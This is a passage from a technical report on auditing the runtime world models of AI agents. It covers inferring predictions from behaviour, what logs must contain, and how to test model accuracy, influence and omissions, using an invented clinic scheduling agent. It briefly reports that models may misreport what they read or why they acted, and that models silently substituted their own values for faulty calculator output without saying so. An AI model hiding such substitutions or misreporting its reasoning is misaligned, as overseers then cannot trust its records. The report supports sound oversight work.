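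Now suppose the true probability is 0.6. At k = 6, the agent presses red and succeeds 38% of the time, whereas pressing green would have succeeded 62% of the time. Its failure rate on this goal is 1 − 0.38/0.62, or about 0.38. The theorem can recover the true probabilities because it assumes the agent doesn't make choices this bad.

Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that assumes only that the agent chooses well according to its own model. The same questions then recover the agent's figure of 0.7, even though that figure is wrong, so this variant is more useful to an overseer looking for faults in the model.

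### Tests on a small random world

The researchers tried a simpler version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and used it to plan. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities, with ten agents for each amount of training.

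| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing goal depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models, since an agent that has seen only 500 steps has a poor model no matter how well the auditor reads it.

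All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them, yet the average error was still low for the better-trained ones. That is encouraging, but these agents planned with an explicit model in a very small world. A language model may predict well but plan badly, and its choices would then understate what it can predict. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might succeed in such a case where their method fails.

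They also prove that the method cannot work for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent performs perfectly if it always picks the action most likely to produce the desired state at the next step, so it needs to know which action is best but not how likely any outcome is. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about them. A clinic agent with no goal beyond its next booking could choose perfectly, and an auditor who studied its choices would learn nothing about how likely a queue is.

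### Random choices, hidden states and local tests

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent may press red on one run and green on the next. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents. The auditor must find out which button the agent presses more often, and δ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent that chooses by coin toss could meet the standard while revealing nothing.

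Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough to recover the probabilities. A goal such as "at most seven times out of ten" covers 968 different orders of success and failure, but the probabilities can also be recovered from a choice between two fixed sequences, such as a single success or several failures in a row.

The extension to environments that the agent only partly observes requires goals that refer to the true states, including ones the agent can't observe, so an agent may reach a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world. Many practical goals are like this, such as getting a booking screen to show a full day.

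Another problem is that no realistic agent is good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that always act the same way in a given state. For any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time. The auditor asks either-or questions about the transition and certifies it if the answers are consistent with the known probability.

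For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, their limit on the error of a certified transition is about 0.04, compared with 0.07 from the original theorem. The advantage disappears for very deep goals, and at n = 1,001 the original limit is lower.

In a maze with 625 states, the researchers' agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were on certified transitions. When they placed a pen and paper on transitions that had failed the test, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

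To certify a transition, the auditor must already know its probability or have a good estimate from records or a simulator. The auditor can therefore use this method to confirm that an agent's predictions are right in places the auditor understands, but not to find out what the agent predicts elsewhere. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be bad planning or a wrong model. Arghal and colleagues suspected a wrong model in their grid agent. Lu and colleagues prove that where an agent performs badly, someone can always construct a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour looks competent, but that model may not resemble the one the agent used.

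### When the goal is unknown

In the tests so far, the auditor sets the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also uses an agent with known preferences, choosing between two treatments, to illustrate how a world model can be inferred from behaviour. But an overseer with ordinary records sees only the action, and may have to guess both what the agent predicted and what it was trying to achieve.

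For example, the clinic agent may book nine patients an hour because its model predicts no waiting. Or it may have predicted a wait of 54 minutes and given waiting little weight. The schedule is the same in both cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls judgements about which explanation is right "very underdetermined" when the goals and the beliefs are both uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives somewhat more reason for hope because it derives limits on what an AI system's beliefs could be, so behaviour can at least narrow them to a range.

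The auditor can reduce the uncertainty by stating the goal. Suppose the agent has to book as many patients as possible while keeping the mean wait under 20 minutes. An agent that assumes even arrivals and six-minute consultations would still book nine an hour. One that uses the M/M/1 formula would book seven, because the formula predicts a mean wait of 14 minutes at seven an hour and 24 minutes at eight.

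### Different models behind the same behaviour

Even a complete list of an agent's predictions is not enough to identify what produces them. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) examines this problem for evaluators who want to build a simulated world to test an agent in. The title refers to a philosophical thought experiment about a brain in a vat that receives all its signals from a computer and can't tell that the world it experiences is simulated.

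An interface, in their terms, gives the probability of every sequence of observations for every sequence of actions. It covers everything the agent could learn about the world by acting in it. A transducer is a machine that could produce those observations. It has an internal state, and at each step it takes in an action, outputs an observation and moves to a new state, according to fixed probabilities.

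Many transducers can share one interface. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, gives a very small example, a pair of machines with two buttons, "continue" and "stay":

```
Machine 1:   A (0) -> B (1) -> back to A
Machine 2:   A (0) -> B (1) -> C (0) -> D (1) -> back to A
```

Pressing "continue" outputs the digit in brackets and moves the machine along the arrow. Pressing "stay" freezes it for one step. Both machines produce 0101 and so on, and nobody can tell them apart by any sequence of presses. Only someone who opened the second machine could learn that it treats the first 0 and the second 0 as different situations.

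Rosas and colleagues describe a robot with a deck of 13 cards. The robot can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck, but it sees only whether the top card is red or black. One world model tracks the exact order of the cards, which has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possibilities. Another describes only what the robot has been able to learn about the cards, by counting the red and black ones that have appeared since the last shuffle. It needs roughly 13² = 169 states and predicts the colours just as well, provided the robot shuffles before it has gone through the whole deck. Otherwise the same cards come round again, so their order matters.

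### Compact models and readable ones

An evaluator would like a world model that is small and easy to understand, but these aims can conflict. One way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave identically. Different starting models can lead to different results that further merging cannot shrink, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest model.

A minimum can always be reached if the model is allowed to contain negative probabilities. Such a model might describe the waiting room as holding two people with probability 1.3 and three with probability −0.3. It would still give correct probabilities for everything the agent can observe, but a reviewer couldn't make sense of its states or use it to generate an example of how the morning might go.

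A third option is to allow only states that someone could work out from past actions and observations. There is then exactly one smallest model, the ε-transducer, which groups all histories that lead to the same predictions into one state. It may need more states than a model with negative probabilities, but each state has a clear meaning: what to expect given what has happened so far.

In practice, no two AI systems behave exactly alike, so Cifuentes asked whether this uniqueness result still holds when their behaviour differs slightly. It does for models of the second and third kinds, under certain conditions. But ordinary transducers that behave similarly can differ so much in structure that they have no common simplification, even an approximate one. An overseer therefore can't assume that what researchers find inside one agent also describes another agent with similar behaviour.

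### Working backwards from a bad outcome

An evaluator can run some transducers in reverse. They start from a bad outcome, such as a packed waiting room at eleven, calculate which earlier states were likely, and look for when the morning started to go wrong. This works only if the next state and the action that led to it contain everything the actions can reveal about the previous state. The card deck fails this condition because of the shuffle. If the robot could move the bottom card to the top instead of shuffling, the evaluator could run the deck backwards.

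When a transducer isn't reversible, the evaluator can still estimate how things started. Suppose the clinic is equally likely to open with nobody waiting or with two people already there. The chance of a packed room by eleven is 0.1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If the room is packed, the probability that the day started with two people waiting is

0.6 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.86

This calculation finds likely causes in the evaluator's model of the clinic. It doesn't explain why the agent booked the patients it did.

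### Fixed predictions, unknown workings

The apparent conflict between the two sets of results comes from different definitions of a state. One set recovers a world model from behaviour, while the other finds that many models fit the same behaviour. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and that the auditor has a list of the possible states. The transition probabilities are then part of the interface, so every model that predicts correctly must agree on them. Rosas and colleagues study hidden states behind the observations, which the interface does not determine.

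An agent's internal workings can also vary without changing its behaviour. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) treat the agent as a transducer too, one that takes in observations and produces actions. Three clinic agents could all switch from red to green at k = 7, even though one has 0.7 stored in a table, another simulates a thousand bookings, and the third calculates the figure from the arrival rate and the length of a consultation. The auditor can recover the prediction by questioning them, but can't tell which method produced it.

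Ehrlich and colleagues also trained small networks, similar to language models, on the output of two interacting transducers. The networks kept a separate estimate of each transducer's state, and changing one estimate usually changed the predictions to match. The researchers needed access to the networks' activations to establish this.

How an agent reaches a prediction matters when conditions change. If consultations become longer, the third agent will adjust its prediction at once, while the first will keep using 0.7. An auditor could discover this difference by asking about longer consultations, but only if they thought to ask. As *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* explains, past behaviour under normal conditions can't establish what a system will do after an intervention.

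Richens and colleagues make a related point about causes. If a full waiting room and a late-running doctor always appear together, an agent could predict both and reach every goal without knowing which causes the other. But it would need to know this to cope with a change to one of them, such as a second doctor arriving.

### A model built for one task

None of these researchers tested a runtime model. What follows is an inference from their assumptions.

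To recover a world model, the auditor would have to ask the same agent every question in the same condition. But the model changes as the agent works, and each question becomes part of the agent's prompt or notes. The auditor would therefore need a copy of the agent's state saved when it settled on nine patients an hour, and would have to restore that copy before every question.

The number of questions grows quickly. The test world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 tries per goal, an auditor who halves the remaining range each time needs about seven questions to find one switching point, or 14,000 for the whole world. If the agent's choices are partly random, each question needs several repeats. That many questions is manageable for a small program but not for an agent that takes several minutes per answer. Testing one or two important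 transitions, as Lu and colleagues do, is more realistic.

The result also depends on when the auditor tests the agent. An agent that has just started an unfamiliar game isn't yet competent at any goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. After exploring, it may know how to finish the current level and little else. If the auditor lets the agent explore further before it answers, the test partly measures how quickly it learns. If the auditor forbids exploration, the agent may fail goals that its model was never meant to cover, and those failures would be little evidence against its plan for the original goal.

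A new goal may also lead the agent to build a new model. The clinic agent might well write a fresh script when given two buttons and ten bookings, and its choices would then reveal the assumptions in that script instead of those behind Tuesday's schedule. The question about a 20-minute wait has the same weakness, because the mention of waiting may prompt the agent to consider for the first time that consultations vary. If it then books seven an hour, the auditor learns that the agent can model the queue, but not whether it did so on Tuesday. If it still books nine, that is better evidence of a persistent fault, though the fault could be in its planning rather than its model.

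The auditor could instead keep the goal the same and give the agent consultation records with the same average but much more variation. The auditor would first have to restore the agent to a point before it wrote the script, so that it builds its model from the new records. If the schedule changes consistently, the agent accounts for variation in some way. If it stays the same, the agent may have ignored the variation or given waiting little weight. The result would show how the agent usually treats variation, but the script behind Tuesday's schedule could still be an exception.

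## What a log must contain to reconstruct a runtime model

An auditor can use early versions of a program, rejected search branches or a copy of the agent's earlier state only if the harness stored them. A useful test for a log is whether someone could use it weeks later to rebuild the model the agent used when it acted. The finished schedule and a bare list of bookings both fail this test because neither contains the six-minute consultation.

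### Deriving the fields

A language model's output depends on all the text that the harness assembles for a call: instructions, retrieved memories, tool descriptions, earlier results and the user's request. The log must contain that text exactly as the harness sent it, because the user may have seen only part of it. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six models answer questions about the US midterm elections, with the same ten search results for each question. When the harness added a sentence, which the user would not see, saying that the user liked a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three sources cited 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A sentence about the user's houseplant made no detectable difference. A stored note that consultations take six minutes could affect the clinic's schedule in the same way, without appearing in the request or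 the reply.

The log must also record the model and harness versions. A provider can change which model a name refers to, so Hagar's software stores both the name it requested and the one the provider reported. The harness matters as much as the model. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, ranged from 35% to 85% across nine harnesses.

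If the agent writes a program, the log needs every version, because the last one may not have produced the prediction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which judges tried to find where vulnerable code had come from, and agreed least when the trace kept only the final file. If one command creates a script, runs it and deletes it, comparing the folder before and after won't reveal the script, so the harness has to save the full command and its output. If a simulation draws consultation lengths at random, the log also needs the random seed, the number that makes the computer repeat the same draws.

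The log must record the agent's prediction before the agent acts, with a time from the harness's clock, because an agent that writes its prediction afterwards can fit it to the outcome. For agents that simulate an action before committing to it, Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the candidate action, the predicted outcome and the decision. The log also needs the observed result, added later, so that an auditor can score the prediction. It must also include the options the agent rejected and what it predicted for each, since these may be the only record of a long consultation.

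### One decision in the clinic

A complete record of the clinic agent's decision might look like this. All the values are invented.

```
DECISION RECORD     clinic-0412
written             Mon 30 Nov 2026, 16:42:10, before the action
previous record     clinic-0411, hash 9f3c...
task                "Fit as many patients as possible into Tuesday morning"
model               requested model-x, reported model-x-1104
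sampling            temperature 0.7, no seed available
harness             version 3.2.1, tool definitions hash 51be...
context             18,204 tokens, full text in store, hash c07a...
  sources           instructions v6, memory note M-31, summary S-4
  rewritten         412 consultation times -> "average 6 minutes" (S-4)
runtime model       queue.py version 3, hash e2d8... (versions 1-2 kept)
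  short scripts     1 command at 16:40:55, text and output in store
  random seed       none, the script draws nothing at random
  assumptions       one arrival every 6 min 40 s, consultations 6 min
prediction          mean wait 0 min, all 27 patients seen by 12:00
  source            output of queue.py version 3 at 16:41:30
rejected options    8 an hour: mean wait 0 min, 3 patients unbooked
state before        booking system snapshot B-1180
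authority           approval A-77, first use
action              submit schedule, 9 an hour, 9:00 to 12:00

RESULT RECORD       clinic-0412-r
written             Tue 1 Dec 2026, 12:20
observed            mean wait 22 min, longest 49 min, all 27 seen by 12:15
source              times from the check-in screen
```

The line marked "rewritten" is the most useful because it shows that the agent once had 412 individual consultation times, which a summary reduced to an average before the agent wrote its script. An overseer who finds this line knows to change how the harness summarises data. Without it, the overseer would probably conclude that the agent had ignored the variation in the times.

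The harness can and should fill in most of these fields without the model's help, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Assumptions and rejected options are harder to record. The harness can copy them from the agent's code or notes, but the log will omit any option the agent never wrote down.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and almost any change to the text changes the fingerprint. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The observed result goes into a new record because filling in a blank in the old one would also change its hash. This chain of hashes helps reveal later edits, but it doesn't ensure that entries were accurate when written, and someone who controls the whole store could rebuild the chain from scratch.

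### How information gets lost between stores

Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's information among four stores. The clinic's consultation times could disappear from any of them.

| Store | What it holds | How the consultation times could disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working context | The text the model has now, and the server's cache of its processing | A summary replaces them with an average |
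| Session history | The full transcript of the run | A rollback cuts out the turns that contained them |
| Environment | Files, programs, web pages and outside systems | The agent overwrites the file |
| Persistent memory | Notes that last from one run to the next | A merge keeps "six minutes" and drops where the figure came from |

A harness can lose a lot of information when it summarises a long run. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summarising methods kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. Extracting the constraints first and pinning them in place preserved most of them. Those tests measured instructions, not data such as consultation times, so they are indirect evidence about runtime models. A harness can also replace old results with placeholders and leave the originals in the session history. On a coding benchmark, this solved as many problems as summarising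 did and cost less. It also suits an overseer better, because a placeholder shows that something was removed, and a reader could mistake a summary such as "average 6 minutes" for a finding.

A similar loss occurs when an agent merges notes in its persistent memory. Suppose a receptionist guessed that consultations take about six minutes. After a merge, the note may read simply "consultations take six minutes". Shah and Kathrotia call this "authority collapse", because the merge keeps the claim but drops the limits on its source. It occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model in a study they cite.

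Delegation splits the record between agents. The main clinic agent might ask a sub-agent how long patients would wait at nine an hour, and be told "0 minutes". The sub-agent has its own context and perhaps its own script, and both may be gone after it replies. The main agent's log would then contain the prediction but not the model that produced it. Shah and Kathrotia's delegation record covers the task, the data and permissions the sub-agent received, and the result it returned. To rebuild the model, an overseer would also need the sub-agent's log.

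When an attempt fails, the harness may roll back to an earlier state and cut the failed turns from the transcript, along with any model the agent built during them. The log must therefore be stored where neither the agent nor the rollback can reach it. Part of the failed attempt can also survive the rollback, because the server saves time by caching its internal calculations for text it has already processed. In an experiment on open-weight models, leftover cache from an abandoned attempt changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. An overseer with a perfect copy of the text could not have explained those decisions, so the log should also identify the cache, or state that the provider doesn't disclose it.

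Shah and Kathrotia built software that records each time information moves between stores, and tested it on 240 simulated runs. Half of the runs contained a planted fault, such as a constraint lost in a summary or a cache left over after a rollback. They compared its records with a log of tool calls and with standard tracing based on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

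| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Records of every transfer | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its source reduced the last figure from 98.3% to 48.3%, a larger drop than removing any other group of fields caused. The results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault their fields were designed to catch. None of the faults was a wrong assumption in a model the agent had built. The overhead was small, at an average of 524 bytes per record and about 20 millionths of a second for most records.

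### What three recording systems keep

Hagar's software, TRACE, would preserve most of what the clinic record needs. For each model call, it stores the complete context and the exact request to the provider. It also stores every tool definition and tool call, the selection and wording of each memory, and any change to the agent's workspace files. Each run starts in a fresh folder, and the agent can't see the logging code. The main test, the election study, used six models, ten memory conditions and five questions, and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 trials. Because the record included the context, Hagar could confirm that only the memory had changed.

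That test was undemanding, however, because each trial had one question, the tools returned fixed results and Hagar switched summarising off. The study therefore gives no evidence about long runs in which context gets rewritten. TRACE has no separate field for predictions, so an overseer would have to look for them in the stored text or script output. TRACE also works only in its own open-source harness, so an organisation that uses a commercial product such as Claude Code could adopt the list of fields but not the software.

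Wang and colleagues' engine, A²E, attaches to existing harnesses and records each run as a tree of spans. A span is a timed entry for an operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and is linked to the operation that started it. A²E stores these traces in a database, so an overseer can apply a new measure to old runs without repeating them. It supports nine harnesses and 23 benchmarks, though Wang and colleagues caution that not every supported pairing has passed a full test. The main published results cover two models on tests of web research, professional work, customer service and command-line tasks.

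GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same programming task in two harnesses, scoring zero both times, but the traces were very different. In one harness, the agent inspected the files with six commands and stopped. In the other, it repaired the code, built it and got the example to work, but ran out of time before the required tests. An overseer could learn a lot from these traces about the agent's progress, but less about its reasons. A link between spans shows which operation started which, but a script can start before an action without influencing it.

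The settings in the published tests would also make reconstruction harder. Wang and colleagues left the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, at whatever value the provider had set. They also cut tool results to 2,500 characters by default. If a clinic agent received only the first 2,500 characters of the consultation times, that cut would be part of its abstraction, and the log would have to mark it.

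*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a narrower approach that uses a ledger. A human expert writes an ontology, which is a formal description of the things in a field and how they relate. A language model uses it to derive the agents' roles and the rules that must always hold. Each agent has access to only part of the situation and can only propose changes. A central program, the meta-agent, has access to everything. It checks each proposal against the rules and adds one entry to a ledger that nobody can edit. The entry records the proposal, along with the new state if it was approved or the reason if it was refused.

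One of Sterling's two examples is billing for drug tests in Arizona. A patient with over 90 days of abstinence has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick screening test detects opioids, so the clinic orders another detailed test. The relapse has moved the patient to a tier that allows only one detailed test every seven days, so the second test is no longer covered. A billing agent still using the old tier would approve it. The meta-agent has the current tier and refuses, and the ledger entry names the rule.

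Sterling supports the design with mathematical proofs and working code for this example and another on disclosing security flaws. The proofs guarantee a complete list of the meta-agent's decisions, but not of the thinking behind the proposals. If an agent consults a language model, predicts a queue and decides to propose nothing, the ledger will record none of it. In the clinic, the ledger would contain the approved schedule and the rules it passed. If no rule mentioned waiting times, the missing variable would not appear in the ledger either.

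### Storing activations or running the agent again

Text takes little storage space. At roughly four bytes per token, a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 400 kilobytes. Saving the complete context at every call takes more because each copy repeats most of the one before. If the context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens over 200 calls, the copies total 10 million tokens, or about 40 megabytes. Storing each passage once and referring to it by its hash reduces this to little more than 400 kilobytes.

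Activations are a different matter. For a model with 5,000 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, a run of 100,000 tokens takes

5,000 × 2 × 100,000 = 1,000,000,000 bytes,

or 1 gigabyte per layer. With 80 layers, that is 80 gigabytes for one run, about 200,000 times the size of the text. Saving one layer for the 50 tokens where the agent settles on nine patients an hour would take only 500 kilobytes, but the harness would have to recognise those tokens as they appeared.

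An organisation that runs an open-weight model can usually reproduce the activations later, apart from small numerical differences, by saving the exact tokens and the model's weights and running the tokens through the model again. This fails if cache left over from abandoned text influenced the original run, because the saved tokens don't include that text.

The same choice arises for the whole agent. A harness can log everything that happened, or save a state from which the agent can run again. If the log includes every response from the model and the tools, a program can play the run back exactly without calling the model. Sterling's proofs likewise treat a run as fully determined once all these responses are listed in order. Playback can rebuild Tuesday's script, but finding out what the agent would have done with more varied consultation times requires a saved state and a new run.

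New runs often fail to match the original, even when nobody has changed the task:

| Why the new run differs | What to save |
| --- | --- |
| The model picks words partly at random | The original responses, with the sampling settings and any seed |
| The provider has updated or withdrawn the model | The reported version, or the weights if they are public |
| A hosted model varies even with its settings fixed | The original responses, and several reruns for comparison |
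| Bookings, web pages or the date have changed | The tool results, or a copy of the outside system |
| The server kept part of an abandoned attempt | The cache's identity, or a note that it is unknown |

Small differences between runs compound, as they do in a rollout. An agent that repeats each of 20 choices from the original run 90% of the time will repeat all 20 in only about 12% of new runs. A rerun that produces a sound queue model is therefore weak evidence that the original model was sound. A rerun is best read as one draw from a range of possible behaviour, which is how Hagar treated each of the ten runs per condition.

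The clinic could afford to keep full text logs and save a state just before each consequential action. Saving a state at every step would mostly be wasteful, since most steps don't change any files or programs.

### Patient data and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's model is also a second copy of the clinic's data, which may include names, reasons for appointments and arrival times. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, so that an auditor can tell that two entries concern the same patient without learning who it is, and keeping the full text in an encrypted store with restricted access. Hashing helps less with free text, which an auditor has to read to judge what the agent knew, and a hash can't replace a screenshot. Screenshots also take far more space, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for a thousand records.

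Shah and Kathrotia want a harness to keep any part of a transcript that fed into persistent memory for as long as the memory exists. If an agent keeps a note about consultation lengths for years, the harness would have to keep the appointment records behind it for just as long. A clinic that has promised to delete patient records sooner would have to delete the note as well, or accept that nobody can trace the note to its source.

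Companies have reasons to limit access to the full context. It includes the developer's instructions and tool definitions, which a competitor could copy, and the model's private reasoning, which the provider may regard as more valuable still. One compromise is for the developer to keep the text and give the overseer only its hash at the time of the action. If an incident follows, an independent auditor can read the text under a confidentiality agreement and use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. The overseer still depends on the developer to preserve the text.

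### What the law and the standards require

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU's AI Act will require AI systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems: the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

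Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention intermediate predictions, generated programs or rejected options. A regulator could argue that a predicted waiting time is relevant to identifying a risk, but a company could comply with the wording without recording one. The clinic's scheduling agent might not even count as high-risk. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. The paper is about failures of delegation and human oversight, not the agent's predictions.

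The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay should give the EU's standards committee time to publish its standards. These will set out how providers can comply, and could still require logs to include predictions.

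Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. The July regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order would come too late to preserve a script that the agent deleted within seconds. The regulation protects business secrets when a company under investigation asks to see the AI Office's file.

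OpenTelemetry's conventions are voluntary, but they may have more influence on what developers record day to day. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and its companion, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers calls to a model. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that the conventions still had the status "Development" and that each recent version had changed them. An undated guide by TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, gives the same status and lists operations for calling a model, running a tool, using memory and making a plan.

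A "plan" span can show that the agent planned at 16:41, but an overseer also needs the wait the agent predicted, and none of these operations is a prediction. TrueFoundry notes that spans don't expose a model's private reasoning and appear only if the software creates them. Shah and Kathrotia found that current tracing formats also leave out what a summary dropped and where a merged memory came from. A developer can send all of this through OpenTelemetry as extra fields, and the clinic could add its predicted wait as soon as tomorrow. But without a shared definition, another company's monitoring tool couldn't interpret the number.

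## Auditing accuracy, use and omissions

A complete log gives an auditor something to test, but the auditor can conclude little from the log alone. In the clinic's decision record, the agent predicted no waiting on Tuesday morning, but patients waited 22 minutes on average. The auditor still has to find out whether the model is generally accurate, whether it influenced the schedule, and what it omitted. Each question needs its own procedure because answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, an accurate model may have had no influence on the schedule, and a model that is right on most mornings may omit the one variable that matters on a bad morning.

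### Was the model accurate?

The auditor takes the predictions that the agent recorded before acting, decides what would count as each one coming true, and compares them with the results. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure is the Brier score,

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent forecasts ten times, at 90% each, that a patient will wait less than 20 minutes, and six of the forecasts come true. The score is

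(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

Forecasting 60% each time would have scored (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. Neither set of forecasts separates the patients who waited from those who didn't. The 90% forecasts scored 0.09 worse, which is the square of the gap between 90% and 60%, so the difference comes entirely from overconfidence. Forecasting 50% each time would also have beaten them, with a score of 0.25.

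If each forecast had a 90% chance of coming true and the waits were independent, six or fewer out of ten would come true only about 1.3% of the time, so ten forecasts can be enough to raise suspicion. But one long consultation delays everyone after it, so ten forecasts about the same morning may provide little more evidence than one. The auditor should use forecasts from many different mornings.

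The clinic agent gave only "0 minutes", with no probability, so the auditor would measure the error in minutes and compare it with that of a simple alternative, such as repeating last month's average wait. If that average was 20 minutes, repeating it would have given an error of two minutes instead of 22.

The auditor can also test the agent's script before Tuesday by running past schedules through it, as a replay check runs recorded moves through a game model. For any past morning with nine evenly spaced bookings an hour, the script would predict no waiting, and the check-in times would contradict that prediction. The test fails if the clinic has never booked more than seven an hour, because the records then contain no morning like the one the agent is planning.

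### Did it drive the action?

To test this, the auditor restores the agent to a saved state from just before the decision, changes the model, and sees whether the choice changes. The auditor needs repeated runs with and without the change. A third group of runs should contain an edit that ought to make no difference. Upreti and colleagues propose scoring agents on both counts, for changing their response after relevant edits and keeping it after irrelevant ones, though they have not yet run the experiments. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

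| Change to the agent's files | Books nine an hour, if the model matters | Books nine an hour, if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 of 20 runs | 18 of 20 runs |
| Script has a new file name | 17 of 20 runs | 18 of 20 runs |
| Script predicts a wait of 50 minutes | 3 of 20 runs | 17 of 20 runs |

Hagar's software runs its conditions in random order, so if the provider updates the model halfway through, the update affects all the groups about equally.

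An unchanged schedule is harder to interpret than a changed one. The agent may have ignored the script, or it may have noticed that 50 minutes looked wrong and used its own figure. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) found that models often replace figures in this way. The researchers gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a slightly wrong answer 15% of the time. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Depending on the model, such silent replacements made up 10% to 85% of the faults where the researchers could tell what had happened.

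In these traces, an auditor who read only the calculator's output would be wrong about which value the model used. Automatic labels did not solve the problem. One detector recorded that the error had stopped spreading, while another recorded that the model had checked nothing. In a human review, the labels for checking were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

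Adeniji and colleagues also ran a chemistry task, in which the models had to look up molecular energies they could not work out themselves. Several models had repeated calculator calls on the arithmetic problems, but none repeated calls here. An agent is therefore probably more likely to override an average of ten numbers than the output of a long simulation. The auditor can reduce this problem by editing the cause instead of the result. If the auditor changes the script's consultation length from six minutes to nine, the new prediction follows from the code and contains no obvious error.

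### What did it omit?

If the model is a program, the auditor can add a variable and see whether the recommendation changes. The decision record shows that a summary reduced 412 consultation times to an average, so the auditor might start by letting those times vary. The table gives the mean wait in minutes when consultation lengths, arrivals or both vary at random, using standard formulas for a queue in steady state.

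| Added to the script | Nine patients an hour | Eight patients an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Random consultation lengths | 25 | 10 |
| Random arrivals | 27 | 12 |
| Both | 54 | 24 |

If the mean wait has to stay under 20 minutes, adding either variable is enough to reject nine an hour. Eight an hour passes with either variable alone but fails with both, so an auditor who added variables one at a time would have approved it. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, with 1,024 subsets for ten possible variables, so somebody has to judge which variables are likely to interact.

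When the model is hard to read or edit, the auditor can vary the situation instead. For example, the auditor could try more varied consultation records, a doctor who leaves at 11:30, or twice as many new patients. If the agent's prediction stays the same after a change that should affect it, the model probably omits that variable.

Both methods depend on the auditor thinking of the variable, but comparing the agent's model with an independently built one depends on this less. A second team, or a different AI system, builds a model of the clinic from the original records, and the auditor investigates the mornings when the two models disagree most. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two builders can miss the same thing, as happened with the nearly identical canoe-race programs.

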